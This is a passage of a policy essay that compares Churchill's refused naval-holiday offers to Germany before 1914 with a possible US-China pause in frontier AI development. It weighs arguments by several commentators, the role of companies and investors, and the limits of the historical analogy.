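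Leaders' beliefs may matter more for a pause than who is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. German leaders could have accepted a holiday without staking their country's survival on Churchill's word, but Chinese leaders who thought a few months could decide everything would risk far more by trusting an American promise. They would also have more reason to want American development to stop.

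Sarah Kreps objects to slowing down AI development for a reason that has no obvious naval counterpart. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AI matches human abilities, when neither country can tell how powerful the other's systems are. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten this period and a pause would prolong it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's objection is strongest against a pause without inspections, because inspectors would give each country some of the information she thinks it lacks.

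### Companies and investors

Churchill could have started a naval holiday by ordering no battleships, since shipyards needed a government customer. Frontier AI companies build models with investors' money and sell them widely, so both governments would have to restrain private businesses. Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Karpf notes that Anthropic was talking about a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares.

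In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accusing Amodei and Altman of wanting to "form a cartel" and to use outside evaluators to police competitors. In the Kreps and Brundage collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe recommend an "AI cartel" of governments and companies. Its members would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Such a cartel would make some military uses easier to limit but would not stop the development of more capable models.

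Investors could also make a pause hard to reverse. In a forum post opposing a pause, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be difficult to restart. Tirpitz may have had a similar fear that naval funding from the Reichstag would be hard to restart. If the post is right, the country whose government could more easily replace private money would have an advantage when the pause ended, and its rival would have to consider that before agreeing.

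### The dreadnought race in writing about AI

No writer on AI appears to have examined Churchill's holiday offers closely. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) mentions the dreadnought only as a "classic case study" of how technology affects international relations. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, and Modern Diplomacy's *Lessons from a Naval Arms Race* (2025) compare the Anglo-German race with the rivalry between today's American and Chinese navies. Writers on AI, such as Ferguson, more often draw comparisons with the Cold War. But Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

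The fullest comparison with the naval race comes from an argument against pausing, Prasad and Welch's *AI Race*. They distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which a competitor has to keep its lead constantly. They class both the dreadnought race and the AI race as indefinite. They argue that if the United States fell behind even briefly, China might see an opportunity to act against Taiwan.

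Some of their history is doubtful. They say Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two in 1908, but those numbers fit the ships each country ordered for that year, and Britain's fleet was ahead. More importantly, their argument applies mainly to an American pause that China does not join. A mutual freeze would preserve the American lead, so it would not give China the opportunity they fear unless China cheated or gained on the United States in other ways. And if no lead in AI is permanent, as they believe, a one-year pause should be less risky than it would be if one side could win the race for good.

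### The limits of one refused offer

Churchill made his offer three times, but to the same few people, so the three refusals are not independent evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases, can illustrate how much the estimate depends on which cases are counted, though none of the results is a sensible forecast for AI. The rule divides the number of failures plus one by the number of cases plus two. If Churchill's offers count as one case, the chance that the next offer will fail is two in three. If they count as three, it is four in five. Counting them as one and including the successes of 1902 and 1922 lowers it to two in five, and adding the failure at Geneva in 1927 raises it to one in two.

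The people who refused were also unusual. Maurer thinks Tirpitz would have resigned rather than accept a holiday. The Kaiser regarded the fleet as his own creation and boasted that when the English touched German armaments, "they bite on granite". But Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 because he opposed increases in naval spending. With a different monarch and navy minister, the same offer might at least have led to negotiations. War broke out six months after Tirpitz's last public refusal, so nobody can know whether another year of expense would have changed German minds.

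The historical accounts have biases. Maurer wrote his for a magazine devoted to Churchill, and he judges Berlin's refusal partly by the war that followed, which German officials in 1913 could not foresee. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* argues that people who compare the two rivalries rely on dated scholarship. Much of that scholarship goes back to Arthur Marder, whose books of 1940 and 1961 put the German threat and the dreadnought at the centre of British naval policy.

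The episode is more useful for showing how an offer can fail than for predicting whether the next one will. Chinese officials might object to exemptions, as Müller did, and an American government could ask them about that before making an offer. It would be much harder to find out whether anyone in Beijing has Tirpitz's influence and his reasons for refusing. Historians know what the Kaiser thought of Churchill's speeches from his notes in the margins, but no comparable record of the Chinese leadership's private views on an AI pause is public.
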